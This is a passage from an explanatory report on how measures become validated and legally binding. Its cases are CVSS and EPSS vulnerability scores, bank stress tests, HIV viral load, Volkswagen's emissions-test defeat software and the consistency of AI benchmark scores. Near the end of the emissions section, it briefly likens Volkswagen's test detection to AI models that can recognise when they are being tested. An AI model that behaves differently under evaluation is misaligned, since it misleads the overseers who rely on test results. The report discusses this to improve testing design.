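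Scores from the first version of CVSS clustered around a few values. According to a history by the CVSS-SIG, the working group responsible for the system, NIST supplied statisticians to help fix this and other faults in the formula. Version 2 followed in 2007. Spreading out the scores made it easier to rank security flaws, but it provided no evidence that the ranking was right.

Version 3 came out in 2015, with a minor revision, 3.1, in 2019. To score a flaw under version 3.1, a rater answers eight questions, and seven of the answers have numerical weights.

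| Question | Possible answers and weights |
|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV): where must the attacker be? | Anywhere on the network 0.85; nearby network 0.62; local access 0.55; physical access 0.20 |
| Attack complexity (AC): does success depend on conditions outside the attacker's control? | No 0.77; yes 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR): what access must the attacker already have? | None 0.85; low 0.62; high 0.27 |
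| User interaction (UI): must someone else do something, such as open a file? | No 0.85; yes 0.62 |
| Scope: can the attack harm components beyond the flawed one's security boundary? | No weight, but the answer changes the formula |
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I), availability (A): how badly does each suffer? | High 0.56; low 0.22; none 0 (for each of the three) |

If the damage stays within the flawed component's boundary, NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* give the score as follows:

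Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Score = Impact + Exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

(If the impact is zero, so is the score.)

BlueKeep, a flaw Microsoft disclosed in May 2019, let an attacker take over an older Windows computer through its remote-desktop service. The attacker could be anywhere on the network and needed no password, no special conditions and no help from a user. A successful attack gave full control, so all three kinds of damage count as high.

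Impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. Scores of 9.0 or above are "critical" and scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high". If the rater had answered "local access" to the first question, the score would have been 8.4, which is "high".

Version 4, published in November 2023, replaced this formula. Experts compared representative flaws from 270 groups, and FIRST built a table of scores from their ranking. The new version also dropped the question about scope and added optional labels, including one for human safety. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) introduced separate names for scores based on different sets of questions, because the numbers "have very different meanings".

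### The rules that made it binding

In September 2007, about three months after version 2 came out, the payment-card industry wrote it into its security standard. Merchants who processed credit cards had to show that none of their systems had a flaw scoring 4.0 or more. Those who failed could face penalties or lose the ability to take cards, so this private rule was about as binding for them as a law.

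NIST included the score in its standard set of security protocols the same year and told organisations to use it in deciding what to fix first. A 2019 directive gave US civilian agencies 15 days to fix flaws rated critical in internet-connected systems and 30 days to fix those rated high. A rater's answer about the attack vector could therefore move a flaw from critical to high and double the time an agency had to fix it.

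The card companies reasonably wanted a cut-off that every scanning firm would apply in the same way, and no better number existed. But nobody had yet shown that different raters would give the same flaw the same score, or that flaws scored above 4.0 led to more break-ins than those below it.

### Do raters agree?

In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 people who used CVSS at work to each score four real flaws under version 3.1, using written descriptions. The researchers focused on the attack vector, user interaction and scope, which experts had told them were hard to judge.

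Attackers could exploit one flaw, in Adobe Acrobat, by getting someone to open a malicious PDF. About 60% of raters answered that the attacker needed local access, because the flaw is in a program on the victim's computer. The other 40% chose the network, because that is how the PDF arrives. The official examples support the first answer but also contain advice that could justify the second. The raters' agreement on this question was 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement.

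Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same four flaws again, and 68% changed the severity category of at least one, as would be expected if each rating had about a one in four chance of changing. Experience and knowledge of the manual explained less of the inconsistency than the questions did.

The study used questions known to cause trouble, so it probably exaggerates the disagreement over a typical flaw. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) avoids this problem by using a random sample of 72 flaws from the database, which is the main public list of known flaws. Two specialists independently scored each flaw, and they gave identical answers to all eight questions for only 8 of the 69 flaws they could analyse, or 12%.

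A low rate of full agreement can make raters look less consistent than they are. If two raters agree on each of the eight CVSS questions 77% of the time, independently across questions, they would match on all eight only 12% of the time, and some mismatches barely change the score. NIST also objected that its own analysts get several months of training and that it double-checks their scores. Still, outsiders working from the written procedure often got different results in the two studies, so it is hard to call CVSS a repeatable method.

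Most of the users already knew this. In the survey, 85% called CVSS inconsistent, and 80% still found it useful.

### Do high scores predict attacks?

*My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (Allodi and Massacci, 2013) compared the scores for 49,599 flaws with records from the security company Symantec, which had detected attacks using 1,277 of the flaws. The percentages below follow from the paper's counts.

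| CVSS score | Flaws in the database | Seen in attacks | Share attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | 7,026 | 612 | 8.7% |
| Between 6 and 9 | 20,858 | 393 | 1.9% |
| Below 6 | 21,715 | 272 | 1.3% |

More than nine in ten of the top-scoring flaws never appeared in Symantec's records, and about one in five of the flaws in those records had scored below 6. A company that treated every flaw scoring 6 or higher as urgent would have had to fix more than half the flaws in the database.

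They also ran a case-control study, the method used in the 1950s to link smoking with lung cancer. The cases were flaws that had been attacked, which they compared with repeated random samples of flaws with similar kinds of impact. In these samples, attackers had used 5% of the flaws scoring 6 or more and 1.4% of those scoring less. Fixing a flaw because of its score therefore reduced the risk by only about 3.5 percentage points. Among flaws for which criminals were selling ready-made attacks, the gap in attack rates between higher-scoring and lower-scoring flaws was 62 points.

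Allodi and Massacci (2014), in *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies*, went further and concluded that fixing flaws because of a high score was no better than picking them at random. The earlier counts don't support so harsh a conclusion. Fixing only the flaws that scored 9 or more would have meant fixing 14% of the database and would have covered 48% of the attacked flaws. The case-control design may have made CVSS look worse, because it matched flaws on impact, which is a large part of the score. Symantec's records also missed many attacks aimed at a single organisation. CVSS helps predict which flaws attackers will use, but not well enough to justify choosing what to fix by score alone.

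### The arithmetic, and what the designers say

In December 2018, Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University objected that the formula is not "empirically or theoretically justified", in a passage that Wunder and colleagues quote. The formula turns answers such as "low" and "high" into decimals and multiplies them, but these answers only put flaws in order and don't measure how much worse high is than low.

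The weights produce some odd comparisons. A flaw as easy to exploit as BlueKeep scores 7.5 if it exposes all of a system's secrets and 7.3 if it causes minor damage of all three kinds. Most companies would probably see a much bigger difference between the two, or at least want to know why the gap is 0.2.

*Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the formula at least matches the opinions of the experts who maintain it. The study built a ranking from the experts' judgements and compared it with the formula's scores. The average difference was 0.13 points and the largest was 0.40, so the formula represents its maintainers' views well despite its strange arithmetic. Whether those views match what happens in attacks is a separate question, as was whether the opinions of the NACA's test pilots matched the record of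 crashes.

FIRST replies that CVSS measures severity, meaning how bad a flaw is in itself, while critics are testing it as a measure of risk. FIRST tells users not to treat the score that way. Risk also depends on whether anyone is attacking the flaw and what the affected computer does. CVSS has always had optional questions that adjust the score for such factors, but most published scores leave them out. TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced* reports the critics' view that both customers and sellers misuse the score.

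This is a fair defence of FIRST, but it does not justify the rules based on the score. Despite the manual's warnings, the card industry and the government used the score to decide what people had to fix, which is a decision about risk. Similar warnings might not stop regulators from misusing an AI safety score. The reply also does not show that the score measures severity. To validate it, researchers would need to show that successful attacks on flaws scoring 9.8 do more damage than those on flaws scoring 7.5, but companies rarely publish what attacks cost them.

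### A score fitted to attacks

In *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019) used attack records instead of expert opinion to estimate the probability that attackers would use a flaw within a year of its disclosure. Their model was a logistic regression, in which each feature of a flaw adds a fixed amount to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of attack. If a flaw's features add up to −3, for example, *p* is about 5%. If someone then publishes working attack code and the model adds 1.5 for that, *p* rises to about 18%. The researchers chose the amounts that best fitted past attacks.

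FIRST took over this system too. Today's version estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days, and FIRST updates the estimates daily. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), its inputs include the software's maker, the flaw's age, words in its description, online mentions, published attack code and the answers to the CVSS questions. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) describes the third version, which was trained on 6.4 million observed attack attempts and performed 82% better than earlier versions.

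*Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) defines two percentages that researchers use to judge such a system. Efficiency is the share of the flaws a company prioritises that attackers exploit. Coverage is the share of the flaws attackers exploit that the company has prioritised. In October 2023, FIRST compared two rules on about 139,000 flaws, of which attackers exploited about 2.8% over the following 30 days.

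| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Efficiency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more | 57% | 4% | 82% |
| Fix everything with an EPSS probability of 10% or more | 2.7% | 65% | 63% |

The CVSS rule covered more of the attacked flaws than the EPSS rule, but it required a company to fix 57% of all flaws, and fixing that many at random would have covered about 57% of the attacked ones. The EPSS rule covered nearly two thirds of the attacked flaws with about a twentieth of the work. A company that wants more coverage can choose a lower cut-off and fix more flaws.

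This is real predictive validity, because FIRST made the forecasts before the attacks happened. But FIRST tested its own system and does not publish the underlying data or the model, so outsiders can check the forecasts only against their own attack records. EPSS also ignores the damage an attack would do. A hospital might rightly start with a flaw that has a 1% chance of being attacked if the attack could shut down the intensive care unit. And FIRST has to keep retraining the model because attackers change their habits. Regnault's air thermometers did not need this kind of updating, since the physical behavior of air does not change.

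### Scoring in 2026

For years, NIST tried to score every flaw in its database. In February 2024 its contract for this work lapsed, and the backlog reached about 13,000 flaws by June. NIST promised to clear it by September but had no plan for doing so, according to the Office of Inspector General. By the end of 2025 the backlog had grown to more than 27,000. NIST (2026) says that its staff processed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, a record, but that submissions had risen 263% in five years.

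On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to score every flaw. It now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to use and to those in critical software, and it has shelved most of the old backlog. It also no longer routinely adds its own score when the submitter has supplied one, so a software maker can often score the flaws in its own products. NIST officials had warned the auditors that such scores might be biased, but gave no evidence.

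AI is adding to the workload. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that monthly disclosures of software flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Before 2026, NIST had never processed more than 5,000 in a month. Flaws found by AI were more likely than others to let an attacker run programs on the victim's computer. Google also counted 141 flaws that attackers used in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. If AI keeps changing which flaws people find and how quickly attackers use them, forecasts based on past attacks may become less accurate.

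Some of the new entries are fictional. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI had invented 54 of 55 flaws from one source, and that they still reached the US database. One of the 55 received a score of 10. A rater who works from a written description can score an imaginary flaw as easily as a real one. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that NIST asked the public in August how to modernise the database for AI.

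The US government has dropped the rule that tied its deadlines to the score. In June 2026 CISA (2026), which oversees the security of civilian government networks, ordered agencies to set priorities by risk. *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four things they must consider: whether the public can reach the system, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and whether it gives them partial or total control. The most dangerous combinations have a deadline of three days. Agencies must meet the new deadlines in full from about 7 December 2026. The order does not require them to use EPSS, although one security executive advised companies to add it.

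### The dates for computer security

Time-sharing was in wide use by about 1970, but most people became exposed to attackers only through the internet, which was fully open to business by 1995. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 is the first broad law that requires makers to secure their products, and its main duties start in December 2027. Narrower laws came earlier, such as California's 2018 law on connected devices. EPSS gained a repeatable method in 2019, when its model was openly published, and was validated by tests in 2023.

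| Measure | Wide deployment | First binding safety law | Repeatable method | Validated method | Binding use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS severity score | 1970 or 1995 | 2024, EU | Not yet | Not yet | 2007 |
| EPSS attack forecast | 1970 or 1995 | 2024, EU | 2019 | 2023 | Not yet |

The adoption lag for CVSS is negative. Merchants have had to act on the score for 19 years without anyone validating it. If researchers validated it in 2027, the lag would be minus 20 years. CVSS and EPSS can also be treated as rival answers to the question of which flaws to fix first. In that case, the discovery lag is 28 years from 1995, or 53 from 1970, and the adoption lag is minus 16 years, because a binding score arrived in 2007 and a validated one in 2023. In both cases, no regulator yet requires the validated measure, so the maturation lag is censored at more than 31 years from 1995, or more than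 56 from 1970.

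## Bank stress tests, HIV viral load and car emissions: two fast cases and one test that was cheated

The four main fields may have been unusually slow, so this section looks at two measurements that developed faster and one test that was cheated. In 2009, US regulators designed a test of the country's largest banks and made the banks act on the results within months. The blood test that counts HIV became a basis for approving drugs about thirteen years after scientists identified the virus. Car emissions had a repeatable official test by 1972, but Volkswagen later sold cars that could detect it.

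### Ten weeks to test nineteen banks

A bank's capital is what would be left for its owners if it sold everything it owned and paid its debts. When borrowers default, the loss comes out of capital first. By early 2009 investors no longer trusted the capital figures of American banks, because nobody knew how many more loans would go bad. A stress test estimates how much capital a bank would have left after a specified recession.

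The Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and two other regulators began the test in late February and published the results on 7 May. It covered all 19 American banks with assets above $100 billion. Bernanke (2009), then the Fed's chairman, said in his speech *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* that the work took more than 150 examiners and analysts ten weeks.

The regulators first wrote two scenarios. One was the average of professional forecasts, and the other was a worse recession.

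| | 2009, expected | 2009, adverse | 2010, expected | 2010, adverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | −2.0% | −3.3% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Unemployment | 8.4% | 8.9% | 8.8% | 10.3% |
| Change in house prices | −14% | −22% | −4% | −7% |

The Federal Reserve set out the design of the bank stress test in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009). The paper estimated, based on forecasters' past errors, that there was about a 10% chance that unemployment in 2010 would be as high as in the adverse scenario.

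Each bank then estimated its losses on 12 types of loan. The regulators supplied a range of loss rates for each type, and a bank that wanted to use a lower rate had to provide strong evidence. The five banks with the largest trading businesses also estimated what they would lose if the market movements of the second half of 2008 happened again, all at once. Examiners compared the estimates across banks and with their own models, and changed those that looked too optimistic.

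The last step turned losses into capital. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of loans and $7 billion of common equity, the type of capital that absorbs losses best. The average loss rate in the adverse scenario was 9.1% over two years, so the bank loses $9.1 billion. It earns $4 billion in that time and has already set aside $1 billion for bad loans. Ignoring taxes and dividends, its equity falls to 7 − 9.1 + 4 + 1 = $2.9 billion, or 2.9% of its loans. The regulators required at least 4%, so the bank has to raise another $1.1 billion. (They actually used a percentage of assets weighted by risk, and had a second requirement for a broader type of capital.)

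The result is sensitive to the loss rate. Bernanke mentions an International Monetary Fund estimate that implied a rate of about 8%, and at that rate the invented bank would finish with exactly 4% and pass.

In the real test, the 19 banks were projected to lose about $600 billion, and ten of them needed a combined $185 billion in extra capital. They had already raised $110 billion of it by the time the results came out. The ten had 30 days to write a plan for raising the rest and until 9 November to carry it out. The US Treasury promised to supply whatever private investors would not, so the regulators could publish a bad result without starting a panic.

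### Was it ever validated?

Philippon, Pessarossi and Camara (2017) point out in *Backtesting European Stress Tests* that the recession specified in a stress test almost never happens. Unemployment in 2009, for example, averaged 9.3%, which was worse than in the adverse scenario, while house prices fell much less than even in the expected one. Comparing the banks' actual losses with the projected ones would therefore provide little evidence of whether the test was accurate.

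Europe's first stress tests went badly. Of the 91 banks tested in July 2010, only seven failed. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but in November the Irish government had to ask for an international rescue, largely because of its banks. The test counted losses on government bonds only if a bank held the bonds for trading, even though investors were starting to doubt that some governments would repay. The French-Belgian bank Dexia passed the next test in July 2011 and needed a rescue that October. Steffen judges both tests ineffective.

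Philippon and colleagues found a way to check a stress test without waiting for its scenario to happen. Suppose a bank projects losses of 0.6% of its loans if the economy grows by 2%, and 1.0% if it shrinks by 1%. If the economy then grows by 1%, a straight line between the two projections gives an expected loss of about 0.73%, which we can compare with the bank's actual loss. The researchers used a curve instead of a straight line, and combined growth with inflation and unemployment.

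They applied this method to Europe's 2014 test of 123 banks. The predicted losses were about right on average, and they explained 43% of the variation in how far banks' losses differed from the expected scenario in 2014, and 21% in 2015. The test underestimated losses in countries with weak banking systems, especially Italy. The predictions from the 2011 test were much less accurate, and its expected scenario was too optimistic.

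This is decent evidence that the 2014 test measured something real, but it came from years without a severe recession. The study also left out 32 banks that had received state support, the kind regulators most need to know about. Acharya, Engle and Pierret found in *Testing Macroprudential Stress Tests* that the tests led regulators to require too little capital, even though projected losses corresponded well to actual ones. They blame the official risk weights, which determine how much capital each type of asset needs. European rules gave most government bonds a weight of zero, so a bank could hold any amount of them without needing more capital.

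A stress test also reveals little about dangers outside its scenario. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds. The Fed had not yet stress-tested the bank, but in the main scenario at the time, rates fell, as they usually do in a recession. Rates also fall in the 2026 scenario.

### Publishing the models

Congress made the American test annual in 2010. Since 2020 the result has directly set part of each bank's capital requirement, based mainly on how far its capital ratio falls in the scenario. In the latest test, the Federal Reserve (2026) projected that 32 banks would take $708 billion in losses and that their combined capital ratio would fall from 12.8% to 11.2%.

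For years the Federal Reserve did not publish most details of its stress test models, and banking groups sued over this in December 2024. In 2025 the Fed announced in *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* that it was publishing the equations and coefficients behind all 21 models. Someone with a bank's data can now repeat the calculation and look for errors. But a bank can also use the equations to find assets that the models treat as safer than they are, and buy more of them.

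On 30 September 2026, the Fed voted 6–1 to make the new openness permanent by inviting comments on the models and scenarios every year. It also voted to average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Michael Barr, who dissented, warned that the changes would significantly weaken the test (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*).

### Counting HIV

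French researchers isolated the virus now called HIV in 1983, and an American team presented strong evidence in 1984 that it caused AIDS. The first drug against it, AZT, went on sale in 1987. Doctors tracked the disease by counting CD4 cells, the white blood cells that HIV destroys. A trial that counted AIDS cases or deaths could take years because, according to NEJM Clinician, people developed AIDS 10 to 11 years after infection on average.

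Viral load is the number of copies of HIV's genetic material, RNA, in a millilitre of plasma, the liquid part of blood. The copies are too few to detect directly, so laboratories convert the RNA into DNA and copy it with the polymerase chain reaction, which biochemists developed in the mid-1980s. Each cycle roughly doubles the copies, so 30 cycles turn 200 copies into about 200 billion.

The doubling is never perfect. If each cycle multiplies the copies by 1.9 instead of 2, 30 cycles produce only about a fifth as many, and the laboratory would underestimate the amount of virus by a factor of about five. To correct for this, technicians add a known number of artificial RNA copies to the same tube, which serve a similar purpose to the reference powder for insulin. Poor copying affects both kinds of RNA about equally, so technicians can still use the ratio between them to work out how much virus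 there was at the start.

The FDA approved Roche's HIV viral load test in June 1996. According to Treatment Action Group's *Something to Measure*, it could detect about 200 copies per millilitre, while two rival tests that the FDA had not yet approved needed 400 to 500.

### From blood samples to drug approvals

The first evidence that viral load predicted illness came from small groups. In *Quantitation of HIV-1 RNA in plasma predicts outcome after seroconversion* (1995), Mellors, Kingsley and colleagues followed 62 men from about the time they were infected. A second study, *Prognosis in HIV-1 infection predicted by the quantity of virus in plasma* (1996), used more than ten years of records on 180 men and found that viral load at the start predicted AIDS and death better than the CD4 count did.

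The largest study, *Plasma viral load and CD4+ lymphocytes as prognostic markers of HIV-1 infection* (Mellors et al., 1997), tested blood from about 1,600 men.

| Copies of HIV RNA per millilitre at the start | Died of AIDS within six years |
|---|---|
| 500 or fewer | 0.9% |
| 501 to 3,000 | 6.3% |
| 3,001 to 10,000 | 18.1% |
| 10,001 to 30,000 | 34.9% |
| More than 30,000 | 69.5% |

The researchers could get this result without waiting six years because a long-running American study had been freezing blood from gay and bisexual men since 1984. When a good test arrived, they could thaw the old samples and look up what had happened to each man.

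Galetto-Lacour, Yerly and colleagues followed 73 Swiss patients with long-standing HIV infections for an average of 14.6 months, and found that the CD4 count predicted which of them would die better than viral load did. This makes sense because the CD4 count shows how much damage the virus has already done, while viral load is a better guide to how fast more will follow. Even so, in 2006 another team found that viral load explained only about 5% of the differences between individual patients in how fast their CD4 counts fell. But a drug trial compares the averages of two groups, so it can use a measure that predicts poorly for individual patients.

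None of these studies showed that lowering the viral load would keep patients alive. Extra heartbeats had also predicted death, and the drugs that suppressed them killed people. Researchers therefore needed trials that recorded both viral load and illness. Coombs, Welles and colleagues began testing this link in *Association of plasma human immunodeficiency virus type 1 RNA level* (1996). Using samples from an earlier drug trial, they found that viral load at the start predicted whether the disease progressed.

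Stronger evidence came from a 1997 trial of 1,156 patients. Half took two older drugs, and half took the same two plus indinavir, which reduced the virus much further. After about nine months, 11% of the first group and 6% of the second had developed AIDS or died. FDA staff also pooled data from several trials and found that patients whose viral load dropped further were less likely to become ill. In July 1997 the agency's outside advisers supported using viral load as the main endpoint for approving HIV drugs. Companies could then win full approval by showing that a drug kept the virus down for about a year, instead of waiting for patients to fall ill.

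Several things made this quick. Viral load is one well-defined quantity, and because the blood had been frozen years earlier, researchers already knew what had happened to the patients. AIDS was killing about 50,000 Americans a year by 1995, so there was public money for research and strong pressure from patients. Drug companies wanted a faster route to approval, and doctors wanted to know whether a treatment was working. The FDA could also use the measure without a new law, because it had been able to refuse ineffective drugs since 1962.

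### A driving test that every car knew

Nitrogen oxides in car exhaust irritate the lungs and help to form smog. Chemists can measure them accurately, but the amount a car emits depends on how someone drives it. In the early 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore standardised the driving. A technician puts the car on rollers in a laboratory and follows a set pattern of speeds, based on a commute in Los Angeles, while instruments analyse the exhaust. The 1975 version, FTP-75, covers 11 miles in about 31 minutes of driving.

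Every car stops and accelerates at the same seconds, so different laboratories should get nearly the same number, and no company can complain that a rival was tested under easier driving conditions. The EPA had to publish the whole procedure for this to work, so car makers knew exactly how their cars would be tested.

A computer can recognise such a test easily. Every car on FTP-75 has covered about 3.6 miles after 505 seconds, and nobody turns the steering wheel. Volkswagen's software monitored speed, steering, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. If the readings matched a test, the car ran its pollution controls fully. On the road it turned them down, which reduced wear on the parts and, in some models, let the driver refill a cleaning fluid less often. The software was in 590,000 vehicles in the United States, according to ICCT's *Real-world versus type-approval NOX and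 CO2 emissions from diesel cars in Europe* (2017).

### How a small road test exposed it

The ICCT, a research group on clean transport, wanted to use cars that met the stricter American limits to show European lawmakers that clean diesel cars were feasible, according to Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers. It was not looking for a cheat. In late 2012 it asked for proposals and chose a team at West Virginia University. The award was about $69,000, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

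For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on Californian highways, city streets and mountain roads. California's regulator also ran two of the cars through the official test in its laboratory. WVU Today identified those two as Volkswagens in *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The limit for nitrogen oxides was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

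| Car | Official laboratory test | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| First Volkswagen | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Second Volkswagen | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| Third car | Not tested | Within the limit, except about 10 times over it on mountain roads |

The laboratory results were much more repeatable than the road results. Three laboratory runs of the second Volkswagen varied by only about 0.002 grams. On a long highway drive between California and Washington State, the same car averaged 0.26 grams, with a variation of 0.21. Anyone choosing a method by its repeatability would have picked the laboratory test, even though its result was too low by a factor of 16.

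The team had checked the cars for faults and found none. They also drove the cars with warm engines, which normally pollute less. The third car showed that a diesel could meet the limit in most ordinary driving. Even so, Thompson and colleagues warned that their conclusions applied only to those three cars, and they did not accuse anyone of cheating.

Regulators investigated, and Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall in December 2014. The recalled cars still polluted too much on the road. The EPA then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained why, and on 3 September 2015 Volkswagen engineers admitted what the software did. Road tests had revealed the problem, but it took a regulator with the power to block sales to get Volkswagen to explain it.

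### Moving the test onto the road

Volkswagen was an extreme case of a common problem. ICCT (2014) measured 15 diesel cars over 97 trips and 6,400 kilometres, and on average they emitted about seven times Europe's limit. IIASA (2017), an international research institute, lists other possible reasons for gaps between test and road emissions, including engine settings and poor maintenance. Even without software that detects the test, an engineer can tune a car to be clean at the test's speeds and temperatures and still follow the letter of the rules.

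The authorities had already dealt with this in 1998, when seven makers of truck engines settled with the US government over engines that passed the official test but polluted more on the highway. The settlement required them to test engines on the road, and West Virginia University built portable equipment for this. Car makers did not face similar tests, although the same method would have worked for cars.

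Since September 2017, new car models in the European Union have also had to pass a test on public roads. The drive lasts 90 to 120 minutes and includes town, country and motorway sections. Because traffic and weather make the results vary, the EU at first allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road. The EU accepted a less precise test in order to get one that was harder for a car's software to recognise.

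Evidence from trucks already suggested that this would help. ICCT's *NOX emissions from heavy-duty and light-duty diesel vehicles in the EU* (2016) compared modern trucks, which had faced on-road checks since 2013, with modern diesel cars, which had not. The trucks emitted about 210 milligrams of NOX per kilometre and the much lighter cars about 500. Some of the difference may be due to trucks having more room for pollution controls, but it seems unlikely that a car would emit twice as much as a truck if its maker were trying to keep it clean.

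A road test still has rules about temperature, altitude and driving style, and makers can tune their cars to those too. Bank regulators also have to choose between a predictable test and one that is hard to prepare for, and so do developers whose AI models can detect a test. Testers can publish the method but draw the details at random each time. They can also keep checking products after approval, when nobody can arrange the conditions in advance.

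### Why a simple quantity was not enough

Measuring car emissions on the road took decades longer to become a requirement than measuring viral load, although nitrogen oxides are just as well defined and the study that exposed Volkswagen cost less than many of the cars' buyers earned in a year. Drug companies gained from a better measure of HIV because it got their products approved sooner, whereas car makers stood to lose from a better measure of exhaust and had no reason to pay for one while the law required only laboratory tests.

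The banks did not want their test either, but in 2009 they needed public money and regulators already had examiners inside the banks, so regulators could make the results binding within months. They could not speed up validation, because severe recessions are rare and nobody had data from earlier ones equivalent to the frozen blood used to validate the HIV viral load test.

### The dates for the three cases

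Banks were widely used by 1900, but giant banks that also traded in mortgage securities date from about 2000. For viral load, the starting date is 1987, when patients began taking AZT and doctors needed to measure its effects. Cars were common in the United States by 1925, and by 2000 diesels made up about a third of new cars in western Europe. The road test counts as validated from 2014, because it measures real emissions directly and Thompson and colleagues had compared their portable instruments with a laboratory system. A written European procedure for the test followed in 2016.

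| Measure | Wide deployment | First binding safety law | Repeatable method | Validated method | Binding use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank stress test | 1900 or 2000 | 1863 | 2025, US | 2017, Europe, mild conditions only | 2009 |
| HIV viral load | 1987 | 1938 | 1996 | 1997 | 1997 |
| Car emissions, laboratory | 1925 | 1965, US | 1972 | Not for diesels | 1972 |
| Car emissions, road | 1925 or 2000 | 1970, Europe | 2016 | 2014 | 2017 |

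Viral load has a maturation lag of 10 years and no adoption lag. The road test took 92 years if counted from 1925, or 17 years if counted from 2000, and the last three of those years were spent on adoption. For diesels, the laboratory test is a censored case because it has been binding since 1972 without being valid.

If the European study counts as validation, the stress test has a discovery lag of 17 years from 2000, or 117 from 1900, and an adoption lag of minus 8 years. Its maturation lag is 25 or 125 years, because outsiders could not repeat the calculation until the Fed published its models in 2025. If validation requires evidence from a severe recession, the test has not yet been validated, and the case is censored at more than 26 or 126 years.

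## AI evaluation in 2026: which milestones it has reached

General-purpose AI came into wide use with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022 and which had an estimated 100 million users about two months later. The starting point could also be June 2020, when OpenAI began giving outside developers access to GPT-3, the model family ChatGPT descended from. But few members of the public knowingly used GPT-3, so 2022 fits the definition of wide deployment better. Spam filters and face recognition are older, but each does one job, and testers can count how often it gets that job wrong.

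One milestone, a binding law, came quickly. The European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024, and the Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. China regulated public chatbots in 2023, but those rules mostly concern the content chatbots may produce. The other three milestones depend on the tests.

### Does the same test give the same score?

An AI model may answer the same question differently each time because its word choice is partly random. Over many questions, the differences tend to cancel out. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs programs) attempted 128 tasks four times each in two separate sessions. It solved 103 of 512 attempts in one session and 97 in the other, a difference of 1.2 percentage points. The totals were close largely because the agent never solved 83 of the tasks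 and always solved 10.

A model's total score can be stable even when its individual answers are unreliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped in families of four, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same skill. Each model answered every question six times. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right. The researchers also calculated how often a model would get a whole family right if it had to answer each of the four questions correctly four times. On that measure, the same five models averaged 86%, and the weakest of the 18 scored 19%.

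The measure is strict. If a model gets a question right on *c* of its six tries, the chance that four tries picked from those six are all right is

C(*c*, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With one mistake in six tries, that is 5 ÷ 15, so a single slip cuts the score for the whole family from 100% to 33%.

If mistakes fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get sixteen answers in a row right 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The best models did better than that because many of their mistakes fell on the same few questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and the other half came from questions it sometimes got right.

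Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one older model had got wrong, so the results do not show how often models fail in ordinary use. People got 91% of the original questions right, but no one answered the same question twice, so their consistency is unknown.

Small changes to a question can greatly change how often models get it wrong. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models gave 78 wrong answers in 108 tries on that variant, and 11 wrong answers on the other three questions combined.

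How much a model reasons before it answers also matters, and users can often set this. Claude Sonnet 5.5's consistency score was 35% at low effort and 68% at the highest setting, while GPT-6 Astra's changed by only 2.5 points. A published score therefore means little unless the tester states the effort level. Access to tools matters too. Kelly and colleagues gave the models no search engine and no way to run code because they wanted to test the models by themselves, but many customers use models that have both.

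Testers also have to decide how to score a model's refusals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has filters that pass some questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that one outside tester, Artificial Analysis, saw this on about 8% of its tasks and counted the older model's answers. Another, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one that counted those answers and one that treated every refusal as a failure. Both choices are defensible. Customers get answers from both models, so a combined score reflects what they receive, while someone studying the new model's risks wants to know what it can do without the filters.

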